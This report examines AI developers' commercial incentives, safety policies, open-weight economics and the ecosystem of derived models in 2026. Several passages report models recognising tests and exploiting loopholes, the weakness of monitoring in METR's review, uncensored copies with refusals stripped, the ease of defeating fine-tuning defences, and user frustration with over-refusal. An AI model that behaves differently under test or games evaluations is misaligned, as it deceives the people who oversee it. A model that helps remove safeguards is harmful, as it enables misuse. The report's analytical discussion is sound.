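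Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". Cases like these give developers a reason to treat vulnerable users better. They do less to encourage tests for rare disasters, because a careless company may not yet have harmed anyone who could sue it.

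Governments also put pressure on developers after the summer's accidents. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, connects disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta with efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A company that can show its safeguards work has a better chance of avoiding rules it dislikes. California, New York and the EU have already started to require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, although most of the practices in them remain voluntary.

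Recruitment may matter more than any of these, because a small number of researchers can choose where to work. Several senior safety staff left OpenAI in 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused. Amodei also emphasizes recruitment in his case for Anthropic's strategy.

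### What rewards speed

A new model earns the most while nothing else is as good. Suppose open models take four months to catch up. If a company delays a model by two months to run more tests, it could lose half of the time it can charge a premium, unless the delay also slows the open developers. A closed rival might be only weeks behind, which makes the delay more expensive.

Investors add to the pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing to sell shares. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, attributed the timing to greater confidence in the guardrails. The two explanations are compatible, and nothing public shows that the filing changed the date. But a company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to show that it can sell its best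 model. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public in November, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026).

Computing costs also make delays expensive. OpenAI said that improving the security of its research had caused "great cost and delays". It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models being watched. A company under pressure to ship could save a lot of money by monitoring less, and users wouldn't notice.

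A developer may also slow or stage a release because it lacks computing capacity, rather than out of concern for safety. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only the first two weeks, and planned to charge separately for it after that until the company had enough capacity.

Fear of rivals makes all these pressures worse. In a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made little sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators. They may be right, but people who profit from speed also have a financial reason to believe this.

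### Is testing keeping up?

Developers in a hurry might shorten their tests. Public evidence of this is limited, because developers rarely publish how many days they spent testing a model. AISI's first look at Fable 5's safeguards was brief, for instance, but that doesn't show Anthropic had allowed more time for earlier models.

Anthropic found that testing too often had made its tests worse. Its first policy called for a full round every three months. According to Anthropic (2026), some rounds in that first year left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as trying a task many times and keeping the best answer. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That was probably sensible then, but by late 2026 a model's time horizon could more than triple in six months, so a test from the start of the period would be badly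 out of date by the end.

The larger problem is that some good tests take longer than the time between model releases. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to see whether its models help people do biological work, rather than just answer questions about it. When it explained its new policy in February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The quick tests had also stopped being useful, because its models passed most of them. Anthropic could no longer use the results to argue that the risk was low, but they weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either.

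Research ability has become hard to test for the same reason. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February judgment that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of dangerously speeding up AI research. It found that most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Experienced staff may well be good judges of whether a model can do their jobs, but a survey of 16 people at the company that makes it is weak evidence for such an important decision.

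Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that models were doing this and exploiting loopholes in tests more often, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. Extra testing time alone wouldn't solve that problem.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic published the first major safety framework in September 2023. It promised to stop developing more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The promise had an exception from the start, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, traces how it grew. At first Anthropic could relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to cover any rival that reached one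 of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that in that case it would press the US government to act.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did, but it turned many of its plans for more capable models into recommendations for the whole industry. One of these was security strong enough to stop well-resourced governments from stealing a model's weights.

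Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defends the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all developers were careful, but each loses by being careful alone. If Anthropic stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet, but said it wanted to prepare.

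Anthropic gave other reasons too. It said the thresholds had proved ambiguous, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act when a model approached one. It also said that US politics had moved towards competitiveness and away from regulation, and that no single company could build some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against the most capable spy agencies. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition".

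Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged honesty. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would force Anthropic to pause, its staff had a reason to decide that the model hadn't. This is a good argument for the change, especially when the evidence is as unclear as it was for Mythos 5 and biological weapons. But it applies to all burdensome commitments, so a company could use it to justify dropping almost any of them.

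Anthropic still promises to delay under the new policy, but its promises depend on what competitors do. If it has, or will soon have, a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop waiting if it loses that lead. If all its rivals with such models can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. If one rival finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

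None of these promises requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to hurry is greatest. Anthropic may still choose to wait. If it goes ahead partly because others are taking similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision. The issue became less hypothetical on 10 November, when Anthropic reported in its amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models.

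The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely saw the change as a broken promise, and that some no longer trusted any lab's commitments. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, partly because a pause would have been a much stronger warning to the world than a published report. They came to see the change as better than leaving in place a promise Anthropic probably wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own rules without copying Anthropic's new risk reports.

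In April, Anthropic responded to some of the criticism by adding a sentence to the policy clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Any company can do that. The original promise mattered because it took away some of the company's choice about whether to pause.

### The Race to the Top and its critics

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a safety-minded company can do more good by competing than by staying out. His premises are that the danger of AI depends on how carefully people build it, and that several companies will build powerful AI in any case. If one of them is careful and successful, it can publish methods the others can use and show that responsible practices are affordable. He calls this the "Race to the Top", and stresses that it doesn't mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

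Amodei's argument for a "Race to the Top" relies on competition for staff. When Anthropic hires someone who was attracted by a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He accepts that competition can also lower standards, and presents the Race to the Top as a way to raise them.

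Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A company has more influence over others when it is in the lead, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic has made mistakes in balancing the two, and also that it has given up revenue and parts of its lead for safety. He wants the industry to slow down, but he rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits of AI are large, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

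Some evidence suggests that other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. Some also built classifiers to block help with biological weapons. The early laws on frontier AI also drew on these frameworks. However, publishing a framework costs fairly little, and the argument holds only if companies copy expensive practices too. By Anthropic's own account, its thresholds did little to create agreement about when the whole industry should act. Companies that copy Anthropic's stricter rules may also follow it when it loosens them.

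Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks commercial ambition comes first. He argues that Amodei's proposals for the industry would all benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Which motive comes first is hard to settle with evidence. If the strategy is right, Anthropic needs money and a strong model to influence others, so it would behave much like a company that simply wanted to win. The best test is whether it gives up something valuable when safety and profit conflict. Anthropic did this to a modest degree when it kept Mythos Preview from the public for two months, although it was charging selected customers a high price for the model at the time.

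The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's dropped promise to pause. The signers include both safety researchers and people who want faster AI development, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. Anthropic said in August that its commitment to safe development hadn't changed. Amodei accepts the tension the statement describes but thinks that staying in the race reduces the overall risk.

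METR studied a narrower question, with access to evidence that the public hasn't seen. Anthropic had said that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR agreed that this was the best guess. But it thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

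The low rating is less reassuring than it sounds because METR's reasoning relies on the models' limited ability. That protection weakens with each more capable model, whereas better safeguards would keep working, at least for a while, as models improved.

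## Why do companies give model weights away?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can sell access to it without paying to train it. Developers publish anyway, mostly because they are behind and need users or make their money from something else, such as chips or cloud computing. A few have scientific or public aims. The Chinese start-ups that lead open development sell much more than they did a year ago, but investors still pay for most of their research.

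### Expensive training, free copies

Training is a fixed cost that the developer pays once, whether the model gets ten users or ten million, and copying the weights costs almost nothing. Running the model costs money because every answer takes computing time. Every host has that expense, but only the developer also has to earn back the cost of training. A rival host can therefore make a profit by charging slightly more than its running costs, a price too low to cover the developer's training costs.

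*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies that found open models selling for 70–90% less than closed models of similar ability. Closed developers can charge more because nobody else can sell their models, which probably explains much of the difference.

Kimi K3 is a partial exception. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, a Chinese report on Moonshot's overseas business, counted more than ten hosts for the model. Several charge about the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and a few charge slightly less. The report found no evidence that Moonshot sets a common price. Few companies have the hardware for a model this large, which may limit competition. The licence may also matter, because large hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

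Moonshot has asked large hosts for up to 30% of what they earn from K3. *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon*, an August Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, reported that the talks were at an early stage and that the companies hadn't agreed on how to split the revenue or check how many tokens a host had sold. A royalty like this recovers some of the income a developer loses by publishing its weights. But it also raises the hosts' costs, and a low price is one of the main reasons to choose an open model.

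### When publishing earns more

Suppose a developer keeps its model closed and makes 40 cents of profit on each dollar that users spend. If it publishes the weights, users spend three-quarters of their money with other hosts, and competition cuts the developer's profit to 20 cents per dollar on the remaining quarter. It now makes only 5 cents for each dollar that anyone spends on the model. The cost of training is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice. Publishing pays only if it makes total spending on the model grow by enough:

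growth needed = closed profit per dollar ÷ open profit per dollar

With these invented figures, spending has to grow eightfold. Publishing would be much easier to justify with a 10% royalty from the other hosts, which would add 7.5 cents per dollar, or with a second product. The last row of the table assumes the developer also makes chips and earns 25 cents from them for each dollar spent on the model, whoever hosts it.

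| What the developer sells | Profit per dollar, closed | Profit per dollar, open | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access only | 40 cents | 5 cents | 8 times |
| Access, with a 10% royalty from hosts | 40 cents | 12.5 cents | 3.2 times |
| Access and chips | 65 cents | 30 cents | 2.2 times |

An unknown start-up might manage growth like that. If it could sell only $50 million of closed access, it would make a profit of $20 million. If free weights made the model famous and spending on it rose tenfold, it would make $25 million, or $62.5 million with the royalty. A market leader with $10 billion in closed sales makes a profit of $4 billion. Even if publishing the weights doubled spending on its model, its profit would fall to $1 billion, or $2.5 billion with the royalty.

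By the same calculation, a company benefits from publishing its weights when it is behind and from withholding them when it is ahead. An open developer that catches up therefore has a reason to stop publishing its best models.

### Finding users and weakening rivals

A company whose model trails several closed competitors can sell it to few people, but many will try it if it is the best free model. Outside programmers then build tools around it, and some of their employers end up buying the company's hosted service.

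Open models have found users. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, had open weights. DeepSeek had just overtaken Google, which had received the most requests for 51 weeks. OpenRouter's customers probably compare prices more than most, so these figures may overstate how popular open models are elsewhere. Cloutier and colleagues report that one independent host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. But the money from that use goes to Fireworks first, and the models' developers may receive little of it.

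Large companies can also gain from making models cheap for everyone. Lambert lists this among the reasons people support open models, calling it a way to "commoditize their complements". Complements are products that people use together, like printers and ink, so when one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. A company that sells cloud computing or advertising benefits if the models it relies on are cheap, and it doesn't want to depend on one closed developer that can charge whatever it wants. Lambert adds that investors may support open models to protect the companies they have already funded.

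Giving weights away hurts companies that only sell models. Cloutier and colleagues describe a fear that if open models stay good enough at a fraction of the price, customers will treat all models as interchangeable, which would be "disastrous for frontier lab margins". A rival with another source of income may find it worth losing money on a free model to make this happen.

### Nvidia's interest in open models

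Nvidia has the clearest commercial reason to give models away, because anyone who downloads one still needs chips to run it, usually Nvidia's. The company reported that data centres brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue in its latest quarter. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reports that Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years, which is about 24% of that quarter's data-centre revenue.

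Nvidia also depends on a small number of buyers. Bao notes in *英伟达开源战略升级*, an analysis of the company's strategy, that three direct customers supplied 54% of revenue in the quarter to 26 April. Some of these may be distributors or equipment makers, but the largest users of AI chips are also designing their own. Amazon says nearly a million of its Trainium 2 chips serve Anthropic's Claude. A closed model concentrates demand in a few companies that can afford to design their own chips. Thousands of banks, factories and government offices running their own open models couldn't afford to, and would probably buy from Nvidia.

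Bao argues that Nvidia can't just praise open models, because a bank won't pay for a room full of chips to run a weak model. So Nvidia trains its own, which also shows its engineers where the next generation of chips needs to improve. *Nvidia bets on open models to lift GPU usage* (Liang, 2026) reports that Nvidia paid $6 billion to license technology from the AI company Poolside and hire about 100 of its engineers. In December, Nvidia launched Nemotron 4 Super with the slogan "own your own intelligence". *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* (Martindale, 2026) links the launch to falling rental prices for AI chips in Asia after the US shut down smuggling routes to China.

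In September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, where developers share more than 3 million models. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave the price as $12.93 billion in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) and promised that nobody would need Nvidia's hardware to use the site. He argued that open models make AI safer, strengthen cybersecurity and spread the benefits more widely. He may be right, but Nvidia would profit from more open models even if he were wrong about safety.

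The benefit to Nvidia is also smaller than it looks. If a customer switches from a closed model to an open one and both run on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia may sell nothing extra. It gains when open models attract new users or draw existing ones away from rival hardware.

### Foreign trust, recruitment and public aims

A hospital in Germany or a bank in New York may refuse to send its records to a server in China. If a Chinese model's weights are public, the hospital or bank can run the model itself or pay a local host. The American company Together AI, for example, runs Kimi models on its own equipment in the US. Foreign customers of closed American models risk losing access, because the US government can order the models offline, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. A local copy avoids both problems, although it may still have faults from its training.

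Publishing weights may also help companies recruit, because researchers can build a public reputation from work that others can inspect. The evidence is mostly anecdotal. Lambert, who helped build the OLMo models at the nonprofit institute Ai2, says open models offered him a distinctive career when he wasn't an AI insider.

He also thinks safety research and long-term innovation need more openness, and that the US is losing its lead in AI science by keeping so much secret. Other supporters worry about leaving such a powerful technology to a few companies. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. Mozilla also describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

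Groups like these don't need to make a profit, so they can publish training data that a company would keep from its rivals. They also have much less money, and none of them trains models near the frontier.

### Why Chinese start-ups publish

Chinese developers have all the usual reasons to publish their weights, plus a shortage of chips. US export bans stop them from buying the best chips legally. After Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers for a while so that it could serve existing customers, according to Wallstreetcn's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*. An American host can buy chips and serve customers whom Moonshot would have had to turn away. A developer that couldn't have met the demand anyway loses little revenue by publishing.

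Another problem has been the home market, where businesses have tended to pay for custom installations rather than software subscriptions. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai earned 84.8% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own systems. A year later that share had fallen to 13.5%, and most of its revenue came from its API. Li reports in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%* that Z.ai's average API price roughly doubled in 2026 while use grew more than fortyfold. So a weak market for paid software explains the company's early choices better than its recent ones, though some of the new buyers may be abroad.

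The Chinese government also encourages open release. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for supporting open-source AI communities, and state-linked companies invest in open developers. China Money Network (2026), in *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise*, lists China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, among Moonshot's backers. It also reports that regulators made Moonshot move its legal home to mainland China before it could list its shares, so the government has influence over the company too.

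### Does the business pay?

Chinese open-weight developers make most of their money by hosting their own models. Several report their sales as an annual run rate, usually one recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. Wallstreetcn points out that some haven't explained exactly what they count.

| Company | Reported revenue | Annual run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 954 million yuan, January to June 2026 | $1.6 billion in August |
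| MiniMax | $117 million, January to June 2026 | Over $800 million in August |
| DeepSeek | About 475 million yuan, January to July 2026 | Not reported |
| Moonshot | Not reported | $300 million in June |

Z.ai is the best test because it is listed in Hong Kong and has to publish accounts. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was five times that of a year earlier. Hosting also began to make money before research costs. Z.ai kept 24.6 yuan of every 100 yuan in API sales after paying to provide the service, compared with a small loss a year earlier.

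But research cost 2.13 billion yuan, 2.2 times the company's revenue. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* reported the results as an improvement because the net loss had shrunk to 2.07 billion yuan. Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) gave a less favorable account. Excluding share-based pay and some accounting changes, the loss had grown from 1.75 billion yuan to 1.96 billion.

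Z.ai's sales rose quickly after June. Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) reported an August run rate that implies sales of about 900 million yuan in a single month, nearly as much as in the whole first half. Six months at that pace would bring in 5.4 billion yuan. If Z.ai kept the same 24.6% of sales, it would have 1.3 billion yuan to spend on research, or 62% of what research cost in the first half. Monthly sales would have to grow by another 60% to cover the first half's research costs, and the company will probably spend more on its next model.

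For now, investors can easily cover the difference. Z.ai raised about HK$31.4 billion (US$4 billion) by selling new shares in July, enough to fund about six years of research at its early 2026 rate of spending.

Moonshot hasn't published accounts, so outsiders know only its sales. Its run rate rose from $200 million in April to $300 million in June, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) put the company's value at about $50 billion in October, around 170 times the June run rate. Sales have grown since K3 came out, but the valuation still depends mostly on growth that investors expect in the future. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's run rate was above $65 billion in August.

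Open developers have some power to raise prices. In August DeepSeek raised its price for output by 2.3 to 4.6 times, the first such increase Mozilla had seen from an open developer. Other hosts can undercut DeepSeek, but only if they have spare chips.

### Do investors see open and closed releases differently?

Björkegren studied how US bond yields moved around 47 model releases (23 open and 24 closed) between late 2022 and August 2025. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets at the current price. In theory, long-term yields should rise if people expect AI either to make them very rich or to kill them, because both give them less reason to save. An earlier study by Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around releases of mostly closed models.

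Björkegren looked at the 15 trading days before and after each release. Many of these periods overlap, so the study estimated the effects of open and closed releases together:

daily change in yield = effects of nearby open releases + effects of nearby closed releases + usual trend + noise

Over the fifteen trading days after a closed release, the daily effects added up to a fall of 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points in the yield on 30-year government bonds, relative to trend. After an open release, they added up to a rise of 0.11 to 0.15 points. When Björkegren combined the two groups, the effect was roughly zero.

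Björkegren also compared the results with those for thousands of sets of random dates, and repeated the analysis without some of the releases. The difference between open and closed releases mostly remained, but the rise after open releases was harder to distinguish from the normal trend. Neither the quality of the models, nor their distance from the frontier, nor whether an open model was Chinese explained the pattern.

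One possible explanation is that open models lead many more companies to borrow and invest in their own AI systems, which would push interest rates up. That would fit Nvidia's hope of selling to thousands of smaller buyers. Investors might also expect open models to bring faster growth or more danger. But the study covered only 47 releases and left out Moonshot and Z.ai, and other economic news could have moved bonds on the same days. It is weak evidence of what investors believe, and even weaker evidence that they are right.

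### How these motives affect safety

A company that publishes to win users has a strong reason to publish early. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic released Fable 5 about 114 days after it finished training the underlying model, assuming training ended in mid-February. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was already 95 days behind the frontier when it came out. If Moonshot had waited another 114 days, K3 would have been almost seven months behind, and far fewer people would have tried it.

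Developers of open models also bear little of the harm from misuse. If criminals use an open model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer the harm, and the developer may never find out that its model was involved. Closed developers don't bear most of the harm from misuse either, but investigators can use their records to trace an attack to their model, which gives victims and regulators someone to pursue.

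Safeguards can also drive users away from an open developer's model. A security researcher whose model keeps refusing reasonable requests can switch to another open model or download a version without the refusals, and so can an attacker. Months of work on refusals may therefore annoy honest users without stopping many dangerous ones, and a developer short of money will be tempted to skip that work.

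Selling other products doesn't solve this problem. Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether the buyer uses it for medical research or fraud. Royalties might help a little. To collect them, Moonshot needs large hosts to report how much people use its models, and the same contracts could require hosts to watch for misuse, though the reported talks were about money, data access and counting tokens. The licence for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 requires a security review above a $10 billion threshold, according to Lambert, but few attackers would reach that threshold.

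Other pressures favor caution. A company that is about to sell shares, like Moonshot, has a reason to avoid a scandal, and Nvidia and Amazon have much larger businesses to protect. Governments can also threaten a developer's income. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist, although US officials accused it of copying Anthropic's model and obtaining chips illegally, not of having weak safeguards. Chinese regulators can delay a share listing, and could use that power to demand safety testing.

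Business customers ask for some kinds of safety too. In Mozilla's survey, 26% of developers named security, privacy or compliance as a problem with open models, almost as many as the 27% who named computing costs. But people who had stopped using open models were no more likely to mention compliance than people who still used them. Business customers mostly want to protect themselves. A hospital will check that a model doesn't leak its patients' records, but it has little reason to pay more for one that won't help a stranger make a virus.

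## How does the open ecosystem experiment, and who manages its risks?

Open-weight developers have weak commercial reasons to prevent misuse, so safety depends heavily on what other people do with the weights. Within days of a big release, outside users compress the model, retrain it and often remove its refusals. Researchers also use the weights to study how the model works and to check its developer's claims. Nobody oversees all these versions, and the most lasting protection is usually the safety work the developer did before release.

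### From one release to thousands of models

A derivative is a model that starts from another model's weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of who shapes open AI, counts a model as derived if its maker trained existing weights further, compressed them or merged them with another model's weights. It doesn't count models that copy only another model's design or code.

Compression, which engineers call quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits. The file shrinks and runs on cheaper hardware, usually with a small loss of quality. Merging combines two models that share an ancestor. In the simplest version, each new weight is an average of the matching weights in the two parents:

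new weight = share × weight in model A + (1 − share) × weight in model B

With a share of 0.5, both parents contribute equally. Someone could merge a model fine-tuned for medicine with one fine-tuned for Spanish without more training, though the result won't always keep both skills. People also publish adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour when loaded with it.

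Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3.19 million models in late October 2026. Hugging Face (2026) had counted just over 2 million in 2025, and said that users were increasingly making derivatives of models rather than only downloading existing ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) used the records of 1.86 million models to draw family trees of derivatives, and found some that ran for many generations. One IBM model had 146 descendants.

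Alibaba's Qwen models are the most common starting point for derivative models. Hugging Face's August report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, compared with 82,506 for Google's models. People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba claims more than 300,000, which may include models on other sites.

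DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash shows how quickly derivatives of an open model can appear. About 11 days after DeepSeek posted the October version, Hugging Face's list of popular models included a compressed copy from a research lab in Austria and another copy with its refusals removed. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model from August, also had a popular "uncensored" derivative.

| Model | Version | Recent downloads |
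|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Original | 117,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Compressed copy | 1.38 million |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Copy without refusals | 27,100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Original | 7.52 million |
| Qwen3.8-27B | "Uncensored" derivative | 1.73 million |

The compressed copy had almost 12 times as many downloads as DeepSeek's own file, probably because few people can run a model with 763 billion weights. So most people may be using a version that the developer neither made nor tested. Many people who want an uncensored model are tired of refusals to harmless questions, and download counts don't show how many have worse aims. The counts also include automatic downloads by software.

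Most derivatives attract almost no users. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a short summary of the same August report, 1.5% of the site's repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. Models with fewer than a billion weights make up 83% of all downloads so far. These small models do jobs like sorting documents and are far from the frontier.

### What outsiders can learn from the weights

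Some safety research is impossible without a model's weights. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a model is planning to deceive its user may need to measure the network's internal activity while it writes an answer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

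Open weights also let researchers check one another's claims. Researchers often report that their defences against harmful fine-tuning of open models survive training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attack the same defences, even the best fail after a few hundred steps, each a round of small adjustments to the weights, according to Casper and colleagues. Outsiders could not have discovered this if the inventors had kept the protected models on their own servers.

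Some large open-weight developers discourage this kind of checking with licence terms or technical obstacles that make no exception for good-faith safety research.

Ordinary users also find flaws in both open and closed models. In April 2025, people outside OpenAI noticed that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and sometimes encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. An open-weight developer in the same position can only publish a corrected model and hope that people switch.

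Many users of open models won't update them. When Hugging Face published its August analysis, none of its 25 most downloaded models had been released in 2026, so all of them were at least seven months old. Alibaba has begun to publish Qwen4, which appears on Qwen's *Collections* page, but millions of copies of Qwen3.8 will stay as they are. A popular base model can also pass the same fault to every product built on it. If a bank, a school and a clinic all fine-tune one model, each has to learn about the fault and fix it separately.

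### Do varied deployments teach society faster?

The most ambitious defence of open models is that they help society learn about AI's dangers faster than any single company could. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make this case as part of a larger theory. They argue that AI is making work cheap to produce but not cheap to check, so the scarce resource is people who can tell whether a system has done what it should. Openness adds to the supply:

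total capacity to check = developer's own capacity + openness × public's capacity

Openness runs from 0 (fully closed) to 1 (fully open). Only the developer's staff can properly check a fully closed model.

Catalini and colleagues describe two ways openness helps. First, researchers around the world can attack a model, study its internal workings and test its developer's claims. Second, people use open models in many industries, languages and legal systems, and each use is a small natural experiment that might reveal a new kind of failure or a good way to prevent one.

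They accept that open weights could make the worst cases of misuse worse. But they think that determined attackers can already get similar abilities from closed models by evading the safeguards, and that most users mean well, so they expect openness to reduce the average harm. Whether it does depends on how much attackers gain from access compared with defenders, which they call "an empirical question".

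There is good evidence that wider scrutiny helps find flaws. For example, when many outside researchers attacked supposedly tamper-resistant models, they found weaknesses that a smaller group had missed.

The argument from variety is weaker, because people learn from a failure only if someone notices and reports it. A clinic whose fine-tuned open model gives bad advice may fix the problem quietly or never find it, so open deployment produces many experiments but few recorded results. People all over the world also use closed models in many different ways. The developers of those models can see the failures in their logs, but the public rarely sees what they learn.

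Three million models also represent far fewer than three million experiments. Most have almost no downloads, and many are compressed copies. Unsloth, the third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face after Alibaba and Google, is an account that mostly repackages other developers' models to make them easier to run or fine-tune.

Closed models' safeguards also vary more than the argument assumes. Catalini and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that evading these safeguards had "proven extremely easy". But outside testers failed to find a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Fable 5, which came out that June. If closed safeguards keep improving, open weights will give attackers more help that they couldn't get elsewhere.

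Openness could also do more harm than good even if most users mean well, because one disaster can outweigh many small benefits. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose openness halves the yearly losses from ordinary AI failures, from $100 million to $50 million, and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster costing $100 billion. That chance adds $100 million a year to the expected loss, twice what openness saves.

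Some of the harm is already well documented. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A safeguard can stay with the weights only if it is part of what the model has or hasn't learned. The most promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this by training several models of identical design, each with 6.9 billion weights, from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Some were trained without most of the biology text that could help with weapons.

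The filter worked in two stages. First, a program searched every document for words on a list of sensitive biology terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small AI classifier then checked the rest and determined which to remove. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had flagged, 8% to 9% of the total.

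The team tested the models' knowledge with exam questions on topics close to bioweapons but harmless in themselves. On the original multiple-choice test, a model could score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers, while random guessing would score 25%. So the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model couldn't compare the options. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge was about the same as the unfiltered model's.

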